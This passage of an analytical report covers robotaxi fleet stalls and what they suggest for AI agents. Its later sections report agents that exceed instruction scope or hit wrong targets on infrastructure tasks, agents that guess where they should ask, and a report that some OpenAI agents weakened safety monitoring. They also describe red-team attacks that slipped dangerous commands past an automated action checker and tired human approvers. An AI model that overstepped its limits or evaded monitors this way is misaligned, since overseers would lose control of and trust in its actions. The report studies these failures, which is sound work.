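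In April, China's industry ministry and two other agencies met officials from the cities that host robotaxis and told them to review their safety monitoring. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, adds that regulators stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles, which prevented companies from adding cars, starting test projects or entering new cities. Reuters could not immediately verify the Bloomberg report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

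Pony.ai and WeRide said their existing services were running normally, but the reported pause in approvals, prompted by a competitor's fault, kept them from expanding. Regulators had paused approvals at least once before, for several months from late 2024, after people in Wuhan protested that Apollo Go would take taxi drivers' jobs.

China gradually resumed issuing permits after an industry-wide review ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) reports that Xpeng had a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou by late October.

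Apollo Go's return to Wuhan was slower. In August, people could hail its cars in three outer districts, though some users in one district waited a long time without getting a ride. Baidu was still preparing a phased return in November, so the August service looks like a limited trial. The company updated its terms on 18 August. Consumer Daily reports that they list network faults, communication failures, hacking and power failures as known risks that passengers accept by booking. Any of these could stop many cars together.

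China's mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The version that its drafters completed in June directly addresses the suspected cause in Wuhan. According to the July commentary, it requires the driving system to handle unstable communications or failed remote assistance with its onboard systems. But the ministry published a draft in February, before the stoppage, so Wuhan can't have been the original reason for the standard.

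Chinese legislators also began considering a revised road traffic safety law on 25 August. It would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while the driving system is active, unless the company proves the system was not involved. OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026), an AI-generated summary, presents the proposal as a consequence of the Wuhan incident.

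### Cruise's earlier stops in San Francisco

Cruise had similar trouble on a smaller scale. In 2022, groups of its cars stopped in San Francisco, and the company said the cars had lost contact with its servers. In August 2023, about ten cars stopped at the same time in North Beach, a neighbourhood with narrow streets. Tandon and colleagues record that the cars clustered in the travel lanes and could not clear the road. Cruise blamed overloaded wireless service.

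Both explanations come from Cruise, which later in 2023 was slow to tell regulators that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. If they are right, the two cases need different fixes. Cruise could have added backup servers, but it did not control the phone network. Wireless service is also most likely to be overloaded when crowds gather, which is when a stalled car does more harm than usual.

### The arithmetic of stopping together

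A common-cause failure is one fault or event that disables many units at once. Suppose each of 100 cars has a one-in-10,000 chance of being stopped at a given moment, and the cars fail independently. The chance that all 100 are stopped at that moment is

$$\left(\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{100} = 10^{-400}$$

which means it effectively never happens. If all 100 instead depend on one server that is down for one ten-thousandth of the time, the chance is one in 10,000, or about 53 minutes a year.

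The table compares two fleets of 1,000 cars in which each car is stopped for 53 minutes a year. The average number of stopped cars is the same in both fleets, so it can't show which kind of fleet a city has.

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cars stopped | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Time with at least one car stopped | 35 days a year | 53 minutes a year |
| Time with at least five cars stopped | 2 seconds a year | 53 minutes a year |
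| Time with all 1,000 cars stopped | practically none | 53 minutes a year |

A company can send a crew to one stalled car almost at once, but when 100 cars stall together, most have to wait. If ten crews each need half an hour per car, the last cars are cleared after five hours. A regulator who compared these fleets only by total stopped time would miss this difference. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy at University College London, said after the Wuhan stall that driverless cars may be safer on average and "still go wrong in completely new ways".

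Real fleets have both kinds of fault. Reliability engineers often describe the mix with a number $\beta$, the share of each unit's failures that comes from shared causes. If $p$ is the chance that a given car is stopped, then

$$P(\text{all stopped}) \approx \beta p$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000 and $\beta$ is 1%, the chance that the whole fleet is stopped is one in a million. Halving the independent faults would make the average car almost twice as reliable but would not change that chance.

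### What the cars have in common

The cars in a fleet share far more than human taxi drivers do.

| Shared part | How it can stop many cars | How a company can limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | A flaw makes every car stop in the same conditions | Release updates to a few cars first |
| Maps | A wrong entry stops each car that reaches the place | Let the sensors overrule the map |
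| Servers | Cars lose routes, permissions or supervision | Run backup servers that fail separately |
| Wireless network | Cars can't send requests or receive answers | Use a second network, and let cars park without one |
| Remote staff | Too many cars need help at once | Add staff, or take cars off the road early |

Consumer Daily reports that Apollo Go suspended operations in Wuhan in August 2024 because of a map fault, a month after several of its cars had stalled and caused congestion.

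Backups help only if they don't share a hidden weakness. Two servers in different buildings may run the same faulty program, and two phone companies may use the same cable.

### A fallback that needs the broken part

Losing the connection doesn't have to stop a car. Perception, planning and control normally run on board, so the car could finish its trip or at least drive to a parking space. It stops if its designers decided that it shouldn't drive unsupervised, or if it needs something from the servers to continue. A badly designed fallback could then work like this:

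1. The car loses contact with the servers.
2. After a set number of seconds, it brakes to a stop in its lane.
3. It waits for remote staff to clear it to move.
4. The clearance can reach it only over the connection it has lost.

A car that has stopped without a connection stays where it is until the connection returns or somebody reaches it on foot. Suppose the connection is down one ten-thousandth of the time, and remote staff are unavailable one thousandth of the time for unrelated reasons. If staff could reach the car without the connection, it would lack both the connection and remote help one ten-millionth of the time. But if they can reach it only over the connection, it lacks both whenever the connection is down, a thousand times as often.

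Nobody has shown that the cars in Wuhan followed this sequence, but passengers described something similar. The cars stopped in active lanes, and many passengers couldn't reach support staff. Either the fault also cut off the helplines, or the stranded passengers overloaded them.

Lu's car eventually left the main carriageway, so its motor and steering were working, and it might have been able to leave much earlier. Zhu told Wang that the cars should ideally have pulled over instead of stopping in traffic, and Tandon and colleagues recommend the same after North Beach. The Next Web suggests that with remote staff like Waymo's, an outage inconveniences passengers instead of trapping them. But remote staff could have done little if the cars had lost their connection, because the staff rely on it too.

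The Wuhan and Cruise cases are weak evidence about learned perception. The cars in Wuhan were on different roads across a large city, so unfamiliar scenes are unlikely to have stopped 100 of them on the same evening. A new version of a perception network might have caused errors on ordinary roads, but then the cars would probably have stopped one after another, as each reached a road where the network failed. Baidu could use its logs to determine whether a perception failure caused the stops.

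The cases are strong evidence that a fallback is unreliable if it depends on whatever has failed. This holds for Cruise if the company's explanations are accurate, and for Wuhan under most of the likely causes. Even an onboard fallback may be unable to pull the car over safely if the shared fault is in the driving software and the fallback runs on that same software.

### Repairing every car at once

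Shared software also lets one repair reach every car, which is a large advantage. Waymo updated its whole driverless fleet in two weeks in June 2026 after its cars had entered closed freeway lanes. Nobody could retrain thousands of human taxi drivers that quickly. A fleet might therefore have more mass failures than human drivers and still improve faster.

A software update can fix the whole fleet only if the company finds the cause and repairs it correctly. Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again by October, and Apollo Go took four months to resume even a limited service in Wuhan. An update also can't reach a car while it is cut off from the servers. If the repair contains a mistake, the same update will spread it to every car.

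The usual precaution is to release an update in stages. Suppose a flawed update would stop each car on 5% of days, and the company first installs it on ten cars out of 1,000. The chance that at least one of the ten stops within $d$ days is

$$1 - 0.95^{10d}$$

That is 40% after one day and 97% after a week. The other 990 cars avoid the flaw, but if the update was meant to fix an urgent safety problem, they drive for a week with that problem. China's new standard requires companies to have a safety management system that covers such remote updates, according to Yicai's *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*.

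A staged release won't reveal a fault that appears only when all 1,000 cars rely on the same server at once. It also won't show how the cars behave when that server fails, unless the company tests for that. The company could cut the connection to a few cars on a closed road and see where they stop.

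## Training and patching for rare situations

Correcting a neural network that misinterprets a scene is harder than replacing a broken server, because no single line of code caused the mistake. Engineers have to find or create more examples of the scene and retrain the network.

### From one sofa to a new software version

Suppose a robotaxi comes to a sofa lying across its lane, stops and requests help. A remote agent suggests a path round it, and the car drives on after 50 seconds. The repair might then take seven steps:

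1. The car saves its sensor data from before, during and after the stop.
2. Engineers search the fleet's recordings for similar scenes, such as mattresses and large boxes in the road.
3. People label those scenes and rate what the car could have done.
4. A simulator produces variants, with the sofa at night, in the rain or half hidden by a van.
5. Engineers retrain the network on the new examples, mixed with ordinary driving.
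6. They run regression tests, which check that the new version still handles scenes the old one got right.
7. They release the new version to a few cars, then to the whole fleet.

When a car requests help, the request marks the recording, which makes it easy to start the cycle of training and patching. If a car misreads a scene and drives on without requesting help, its recording isn't marked this way. The Star reports that in May 2026, Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo that swerved through traffic cones into a closed freeway lane, then drove past a truck and workers. Slade pressed the support button, but nobody answered until the car had left the freeway. To find mistakes like this, a company depends on complaints, police reports and automatic searches for odd manoeuvres.

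Regression tests matter because a repair can do more harm than the original problem. Suppose the fleet meets a sofa once in a million miles and the new version always gets round it. But the retraining also makes the cars brake for pale patches of asphalt once in 10,000 miles. Over a million miles, the update prevents one stall and causes 100 needless stops. The chance of catching the new mistake at least once in $m$ miles of replayed driving is

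$$1 - e^{-m/10{,}000}$$

That is under 10% for 1,000 miles and 95% for 30,000. A test set made up only of sofas would never reveal it.

### Repairs that avoid the problem

A company can also keep its cars away from a situation they handle badly. Waymo has closed flood-prone roads to its cars, paused its San Francisco service ahead of storms and taken its cars off freeways. The blackout marker it introduced after December 2025 is less restrictive, because cars still drive through the affected area, but with extra information that somebody at the company has to supply.

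An investigator could tell such a patch from a learned improvement by taking the patch away. If a car stays out of deep water on a road that nobody has marked as likely to flood, its software has improved. A car that stays out only because its map keeps it off roads marked as likely to flood may be as bad at judging water as before.

A company can apply a patch within hours and predict its effect, while retraining takes longer and may not work. But a fleet patched to avoid floods records fewer of them, so engineers have less data for training. Waymo plans to keep testing on California's freeways with a specialist in the car, which partly solves this problem there.

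Patches also make stall rates harder to interpret. Suppose a fleet drives 90% of its miles on easy streets, with one assisted stop per 250 miles, and 10% on difficult streets, with one per 50. The overall rate is one per 179 miles. If the company closes the difficult streets, the rate falls by 29% to one per 250 miles, although the software hasn't changed.

### Searching millions of miles for rare scenes

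Waymo's researchers described the search and labelling steps in detail when they released a set of rare scenes for other researchers to use. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the search on 6.4 million miles of driving logs. Automatic rules and Google's Gemini model narrowed these to 6,888 miles. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or roughly one mile in 3,000 of the original logs.

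The rules search for scenes such as a uniformed person directing traffic, a flooded road or a group of cyclists. They rely on labels that software has attached to the recordings, so a search for animals may miss one that the software labelled as a bush. Gemini's searches and manual selection can recover some of these cases, but only if somebody thinks to look for them.

The dataset contains 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each. A driving model receives images from eight cameras, the car's movement over the past few seconds and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It outputs a path for the next five seconds. For each scene, experts rated three possible paths out of 10. They deducted two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one point for needless braking or inefficiency. They deducted further points when a path had several faults at once.

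A model's path gets the full rating $s$ of an expert-rated path if it stays close enough to it. Otherwise the score shrinks:

$$\text{score} = s \times 0.1^{\max(r-1,\;0)}$$

Here $r$ is the distance between the two paths divided by the permitted distance. At 40 km/h or more, the permitted sideways distance three seconds ahead is one metre, so a path 1.3 metres to the side of one rated 10 scores about 5. The model's score is its best against any of the three rated paths, averaged over two moments, with a minimum of 4.

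Training on the rare clips raised the score of a simple Gemini-based model from 7.14 to 7.22. Adding more cameras raised it to 7.30, and letting the model generate several answers raised it to 7.39. So the rare examples helped about as much as the extra cameras. Outside teams did better on the public leaderboard, as of autumn 2025:

| Model | Method | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | Small image network | 7.54 |
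| AutoVLA | Language model that reasons before choosing a path | 7.56 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion model, which refines random paths | 7.72 |
| HMVLM | Language model that reasons before choosing a path | 7.74 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion model, which refines random paths | 7.78 |
| Poutine | Language model that reasons before choosing a path | 7.99 |

Reasoning alone doesn't explain the ranking, since one reasoning model came first and another barely beat the small image network. Xu and colleagues attribute much of Poutine's lead over AutoVLA to its reward. Poutine's reward was based on the experts' scores, while AutoVLA's was based on closeness to the path the car actually took. The two models also used different training data.

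A model can average near 8 and still do badly in many scenes. For example, a model that scores 9 in 80% of the scenes and the minimum of 4 in the other 20% averages 8.0. In that 20%, its path is far from any path the experts rated, or close to one they rated very badly.

The scores are also a poor guide to when a car should stop. If a needless stop loses one point and an unsafe path loses two, by Chow's rule a car should stop only when the chance of an unsafe outcome is above 50%. The threshold was 0.1% in the earlier example, which used more realistic penalties. Because the test uses recordings, the model's choice never changes what happens next, so the test can't show whether the car would have got stuck. Xu and colleagues accepted this limitation because realistic sensor simulation needs too much computing power.

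### Simulating events the fleet never recorded

A world model is a network that predicts what a car's sensors will record next. In general form, it estimates

$$P(o_{t+1} \mid o_1, \dots, o_t,\; a_t,\; c)$$

where $o_t$ is the sensor data at time $t$, $a_t$ is what the car does, and $c$ is any further instruction, such as "heavy snow". The simulator draws the next moment from this estimate and passes it to the driving software, which chooses an action. Then the cycle repeats.

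*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a huge, varied collection of videos. Waymo trained the model further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's actions, rearrange the road and the traffic, or describe a scene in words. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo would have detected there. The example scenes include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex.

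The ability to change the car's actions may be a world model's most useful feature for studying stalls. In Waymo's example, a car yielded and engineers want to know whether it could safely have driven more confidently. Older simulators rebuild a scene from recorded images and break down when the car moves far from its original route, because they have no images from there. A company could use a world model to simulate what would have happened in thousands of stops if each car had driven on. The results would still depend on how realistically the model moves the pedestrians and other cars.

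Waymo's post includes impressive pictures but no measurements, such as how much the simulated lidar data differs from real data or how many mistakes training in the simulator prevented. A useful experiment would be to train one version of the driving software with simulated floods and another without, then compare them on recordings of real floods.

The February post includes a simulated scene of a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in the water. About two months later, a Waymo drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. This shows that a company can think of a hazard, and even simulate it, without having solved it on the road. It doesn't prove that the simulator failed, because the San Antonio road was faster and nobody outside Waymo knows whether the company had used simulated floods to train or test that version of the software.

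### Models that explain the scene before they drive

A vision-language model learns from both images and text, so it may have learned useful information about objects that never appear in driving data. The chip company NVIDIA used this idea to build the driving model presented in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025).

The model receives video from two front cameras, the car's recent motion and sometimes a route. It first writes a short explanation that links what it has detected to a decision, such as moving right to avoid construction barriers. It then outputs a path for roughly the next six seconds. NVIDIA trained it on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries and on 700,000 clips with written explanations, then used reinforcement learning to improve the explanations and the driving.

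To measure accuracy on recordings, NVIDIA let the model propose six paths and counted only the one closest to the path the car really took:

$$\min_{k=1,\dots,6}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\lVert \hat{x}^{(k)}_t - x_t \big\rVert$$

Here $\hat{x}^{(k)}_t$ is the position in proposal $k$ at time $t$, and $x_t$ is the recorded position. This measure is generous, because a real car has to pick one path without knowing which is best. The comparison model was trained on the same clips but without explanations.

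| Test | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded ordinary scenes, average error | 0.83 m | 0.79 m |
| Recorded difficult scenes, average error | 0.99 m | 0.87 m |
| Simulation, car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Simulation, close encounter with another road user | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |

The error fell by about an eighth in difficult scenes and a twentieth in ordinary ones, so the explanations seem to help most where they are most needed. All the test recordings came from areas that NVIDIA had kept out of the training data, so this is decent evidence of generalisation to new places.

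The simulated results are weaker. NVIDIA used only 75 scenes, so the drop in close encounters amounts to about one scene, well within the margin of error. The other simulated road users also followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. NVIDIA also tested the model in a car on city streets, where the model took 99 milliseconds per decision, but none of the results come from a driverless service.

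The model can also plan a stall when its explanation of what the car should do is correct. Before reinforcement learning, its explanation at one stop sign was that the car should stop and then accelerate, but its planned path stopped halfway and never set off again.

When NVIDIA rewarded only good explanations, their average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of cases in which the path matched the explanation fell from 62% to 53%. When NVIDIA also rewarded agreement between the two, the share rose to 85%. A remote agent who reads a sensible explanation should therefore not assume that the car will follow it.

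The model gets the reward for agreement only if its explanation matches an entry on a fixed list of driving decisions, which is a drawback in unfamiliar situations. The list may be enough for a car that needs to slow down for a strange object, but it may not include the right decision if a firefighter wants the car to reverse over a kerb.

### What the public record says about trends

If better tools leave fewer situations in which the cars fail, the simplest public evidence would be a falling rate of stalls or requests for help per mile. Robotaxi operators do not publish their requests for help per mile, and all seven companies that Senator Markey asked refused to disclose them. Waymo has given no figures to support its claim that edge cases are becoming rarer.

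California's stoppage reports should help, since the CPUC ordered them partly to assess safety trends over time. But the public versions omit much of the detail. Platform Aeronaut's index of the filings shows that Waymo's public file of individual stoppages has only one row in every quarter from the start of 2025 to the middle of 2026. Waymo disclosed 1,593 such stops for the afternoon and evening of the December 2025 blackout, so the public file for that quarter can't be complete. The missing data was probably redacted, since Waymo claims confidentiality over its quarterly stoppage data.

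Data from other companies doesn't fill the gap. Zoox's file for the second quarter of 2026 has 935 rows for its driverless cars, according to Platform Aeronaut. The file shows that a company can publish such records, but one quarter from a small pilot service is too little to show a trend. Tesla's Bay Area ride service has a human in the driver's seat, and its permit doesn't require these reports (Electrek, 2026).

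The best available data on the trend cover only two quarters. Hubbard found one remotely assisted stop per 206 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Waymo's mileage in the state rose from at least 28.1 million to 33.3 million between those quarters, so the number of assisted stops probably rose by almost a fifth.

Each quarter had well over 100,000 stops, so chance alone is unlikely to have hidden a large improvement, but other changes could have. The Star reports that Waymo took its cars off freeways during the second quarter and resumed freeway routes in late July. Freeway miles probably involve fewer stops, so the rate depends partly on how long the cars were off the freeways in each quarter. The third quarter also included the 4 July gridlock, and the counts for both quarters include stops in ordinary congestion. The flat rate over six months is weak evidence against Waymo's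 claim, and it is almost no evidence of how the cars handle unfamiliar scenes.

A longer series would be much more informative. Waymo drove 1.1 million miles in California in June 2024 and 9.0 million in June 2026, an eightfold increase. Stoppage reporting began only in 2025, but even those figures would show whether growing experience had made stalls rarer if they were public and sorted by cause.

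### Shared learning and the limits of imagination

Robotaxis may get better at handling rare situations because one repair can reach the whole fleet and general models could reduce the number of separate repairs. For example, a model that has learned about elephants from videos may not need training examples of elephants on the road. Systems that detect unfamiliar objects have also improved quickly on public tests.

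Koopman is more pessimistic. He told The Star that the technology "struggles to know when it's in a novel situation", is prone to overconfidence in such situations, and often doesn't request help. If so, work on fixing the mistakes that matter most starts late or not at all. Koopman also argues that Waymo has relied on remote operators instead of solving the underlying problems. Waymo's work on world models and rare scenes shows that it is at least trying to solve them too.

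Simulation has a similar weakness, because engineers choose what to simulate. In the earlier heavy-tail example, a fleet that has driven a billion miles still meets about 1,500 events a week of kinds it hasn't seen before. Suppose engineers think of the kinds that make up 60% of those events, and simulated training works for 80% of that share. That would resolve 48% of the events and leave 780 a week. Even perfect training on every imagined scene would leave 600. Adding more variants of the same scenes would reduce that number only if what the network learns from them carries over to scenes nobody imagined.

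The two sides disagree mainly about whether training on past rare situations helps the cars handle new ones, and a company could measure this. Every quarter, it could freeze a version of its software, collect the rare scenes that the fleet meets over the next three months, and replay them to find the share that the frozen version gets wrong. If that share falls from one quarter to the next, the cars are getting better at situations they have never met. If they improve only on old scenes, the company is fixing rare situations one at a time.

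## What the record suggests for AI agents in other work

An AI agent is a model that uses tools such as a command line or a web browser to carry out a multi-step task with limited supervision. It might repair software, research a legal question or manage a company's servers. Like a robotaxi, it can encounter a situation where its training gives it little guidance and nobody is watching.

In LawNext's *What Legal Innovators Can Learn about Agentic AI from Waymo*, the consultant Ken Crutchfield compares AI agents in law to robotaxis and predicts that agents will become more useful to lawyers as more lawyers adopt them, with some chaos along the way. That part of the analogy looks weak because client confidentiality keeps law firms from freely pooling their mistakes, whereas a robotaxi company can use a stop in one city to retrain every car it owns.

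In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo says that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that "physical AI" has no refresh button. This contrast with other AI is fair for chatbots, whose users can ask for another answer. It fits agents less well, because refreshing the page won't restore a database that an agent has deleted.

The robotaxi record suggests that an AI agent needs a safe action to take when it is uncertain, and that the people who help it need enough capacity for the hour of highest demand. It also suggests that copies of one model tend to become uncertain or fail at the same time, and that a good average can hide rare but demanding situations.

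### When an unsure agent acts anyway

Waymo trains its cars to request guidance at traffic lights that aren't working, as Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) explains. Coding agents, which write and run software, ask for guidance much less consistently.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), Ji, Zhang and colleagues gave agents 69 kinds of routine infrastructure job, such as deleting an old branch of a code project or rolling back a release. They worded each job in 32 ways, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it named the target and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents worked in sealed test environments and could act without approval. An automatic check compared the files and services before and after the agents acted.

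Each agent combined a model with a harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools. The table shows the share of all runs with each outcome. In most of the remaining runs, the agent made a plan, refused, or stopped without asking a useful question.

| Harness and model | Did only what the user intended | Hit a wrong target or went too far | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
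| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

The agent that almost never asked got the most jobs right, so a test that counted only completed jobs would have ranked it first, even though it also did the most damage.

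When the instruction was vaguest about the target, the agents still acted in 59.5% of runs, and only 8.6% of those runs ended with the intended change and nothing else. Under Chow's rule, acting with a 91% chance of error makes sense only if an error is at most slightly worse than asking a question.

Possible damage also barely affected whether the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0% when it would have affected a shared or live system. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives an agent an obvious question to ask, while danger alone doesn't. Their test had only two levels of danger and used models that are no longer new, but 1.5 points is a very small difference for a factor that ought to dominate the decision.

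Newer models don't ask for clarification much more often than older ones. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed or blurred information in 48 computer tasks and tested five models in four harnesses. Agents asked for clarification in 8.5–10.7% of the underspecified runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth.

Huang and colleagues also estimated how much full answers to those questions would have helped. When the goal was missing, the success rate would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%. When a restriction was missing, such as a ban on opening certain files, it would have risen only from 0% to 3.2%, because the agents seldom asked about restrictions. Asking for help is useful only if the system notices that something is missing, and in this respect the agents resemble the cars that misread a closed freeway lane and drove in.

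Agents that work with people show some ability to recognize difficult tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined half a million sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 35% of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request and 11% to seek approval before an action. Anthropic cautions that the agent may still stop at the wrong moments.

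Developers can also train agents to ask questions when instructions are vague. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in a test set. Across vague and complete instructions, it correctly judged whether a question was needed in about 84% of cases. But in software tasks, according to *Asking What Matters* (2026), performance often levels off or falls as agents ask more questions, while the burden on the user keeps rising.

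In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. These agents continued where a robotaxi would probably have stopped.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Models make a simpler version of the same choice whenever they answer a factual question. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

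$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate excludes every question the model got right, so it describes what the model does when it lacks the full answer. In the fall of 2026, it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both OpenAI models run at maximum effort.

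Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One guesses on 59% of the other 40 and gets about 24 wrong, so 28% of its answers are wrong. The other guesses on 4% and gets one or two wrong, under 3% of its answers. A test that counts only correct answers gives both the same score.

Knowing more doesn't stop a model from guessing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the company's ranking, at 68%, but its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 46. So it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly 70% of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher net score, 54, because it declined to answer more often, though that score implies an accuracy of only about 59%.

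The tendency to guess can also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-6 Astra's predecessor to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, on an older set of questions. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. Such large differences between capable models suggest that guessing depends heavily on how developers train them. But recalling a fact is a different task from managing a server, so a low rate on this test is only indirect evidence that an agent would stop before deleting the wrong file.

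### Human approval under load

When too many robotaxis requested help during the San Francisco blackout, the requests queued and the cars waited in the street. When coding agents send too many requests, the people supervising them can instead approve the requests without reading them.

By default, Claude Code used to ask permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests. The rate had risen to 97% by the time Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which may be because they read a few large questions more carefully than many small ones, or just because they had stronger preferences about plans.

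A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a real developer would. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was promoting an automatic alternative. But neither point easily explains why the catch rate fell so far within a session. Simon Willison, an independent programmer and blogger, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real.

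The alternative, auto mode, has a second model check the agent's actions and block the risky ones. It stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer. As Willison points out, it still missed 11%. In this practical form of learning to defer, the agent turns to the user less often, mainly when it can't find a safer route or when the second model has blocked it three times in a row or 20 times in a session.

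Auto mode lowers the ordinary load, but a company still has to plan for a surge. Suppose its agents handle 1,000 vague tasks an hour and its staff can answer 120 questions an hour. If the agents ask at the lowest rate that Huang and colleagues measured, 8.5%, they send 85 questions an hour and the staff keep up. If the company moves all its agents to the harness with the 26.6% rate, they send 266, and the backlog grows by 146 an hour. The staff can then either let agents wait or approve requests faster than they can read them. Approving unread requests is more dangerous because the dashboard would show no queue.

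Nobody seems to have published a study of such an hour. Ji and colleagues ran tasks in isolation, as did Huang and colleagues, and nobody answered the agents' questions. Anthropic's experiment measured tired individuals rather than an overloaded team.

### Copies that make the same mistake

A company that runs 1,000 agents may be running 1,000 copies of one model. An instruction that misleads one copy will probably mislead others, so the copies can fail from a common cause.

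Huang and colleagues ran every task three times with each combination of model and harness, which makes it possible to see how far failures cluster. One of their models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, failed about 70% of its attempts at underspecified tasks, leaving out the tasks with a missing restriction, where no agent ever succeeded. If the attempts were independent, all three would fail in

$$0.70^3 \approx 34\%$$

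of cases. In fact all three failed in about 52%. Running the agent again was therefore much less useful than its average success rate suggests.

Part of this clustering comes from the tasks themselves, since other models would also fail a very hard task. The result shows that repeated attempts share failures, but it doesn't show how much a company would gain by using several different models.

Even very different checkers can miss the same dangers. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers stopped only six of those. They would have stopped about 17 if they had caught these at the same rate as the rest, so the commands auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to spot too. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

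As with cars, one repair to an agent's shared software can reach every copy. The safety research company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with dangerous actions it had inserted into records of real coding work, and Anthropic strengthened the checker in response. On new attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the improved checker caught about half of those the old version would have missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version caught. The improvement is good evidence that the repair generalised, though the new misses are a small example of an update introducing mistakes in every copy at once.

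### What an average leaves out

Most of what agents do is harmless. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic judged that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But a long task involves many actions. If irreversible ones were spread evenly, the chance that a task of 100 actions included at least one would be

$$1 - 0.992^{100} \approx 55\%$$

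In reality they probably cluster in certain jobs, so many tasks would include none and a few would include several. Anthropic warns that its reassuring averages can hide riskier uses. It also found that humans were involved in 67% of actions on highly complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

The same agents can be much less safe in some jobs than in others. Ji and colleagues found that agents exceeded the scope of their instructions in 16.0% of runs on software release tasks and in 77.2% on tasks involving infrastructure and monitoring. If 95% of an agent's runs were of the first kind and 5% were of the second, its overall rate would be about 19%. A manager who saw only that figure would have little reason to suspect the infrastructure work. The 77.2% comes from a small number of tasks, but the rate for controlling deployments and traffic was also high, at 59.8%.

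Average success rates on well-written instructions can also mislead a company choosing a model. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates when the instructions were complete. When information was vague or missing, they came fourth and fifth out of five.

### Halfway through moving a database

Stopping is a poor fallback for an agent whose task is safe only before it starts or after it finishes. Suppose an agent is moving an online shop's million customer records to a new server in batches, deleting each batch from the old server after copying it. After 600,000 records, it reaches a batch in a format it can't interpret.

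The website still uses the old server, so 600,000 customers can't log in. Suppose the outage does 50 units of harm a minute until the agent finishes the move or undoes it. Finishing takes five minutes and has a 5% chance of corrupting records, which would do 10,000 units of harm. Undoing takes ten minutes, with a 0.1% chance of corruption because the agent has handled those records once. If the agent stops and asks, the answer removes that risk, and the agent can then finish in five minutes.

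| Choice | Harm from the outage | Expected harm from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish now | 250 | 500 | 750 |
| Undo the move | 500 | 10 | 510 |
| Halt, with an answer after 30 minutes | 1,750 | 0 | 1,750 |
| Halt, with an answer after 8 hours | 24,250 | 0 | 24,250 |

The agent should undo the move and then ask. Halting first is better only if the answer arrives within $t$ minutes, where

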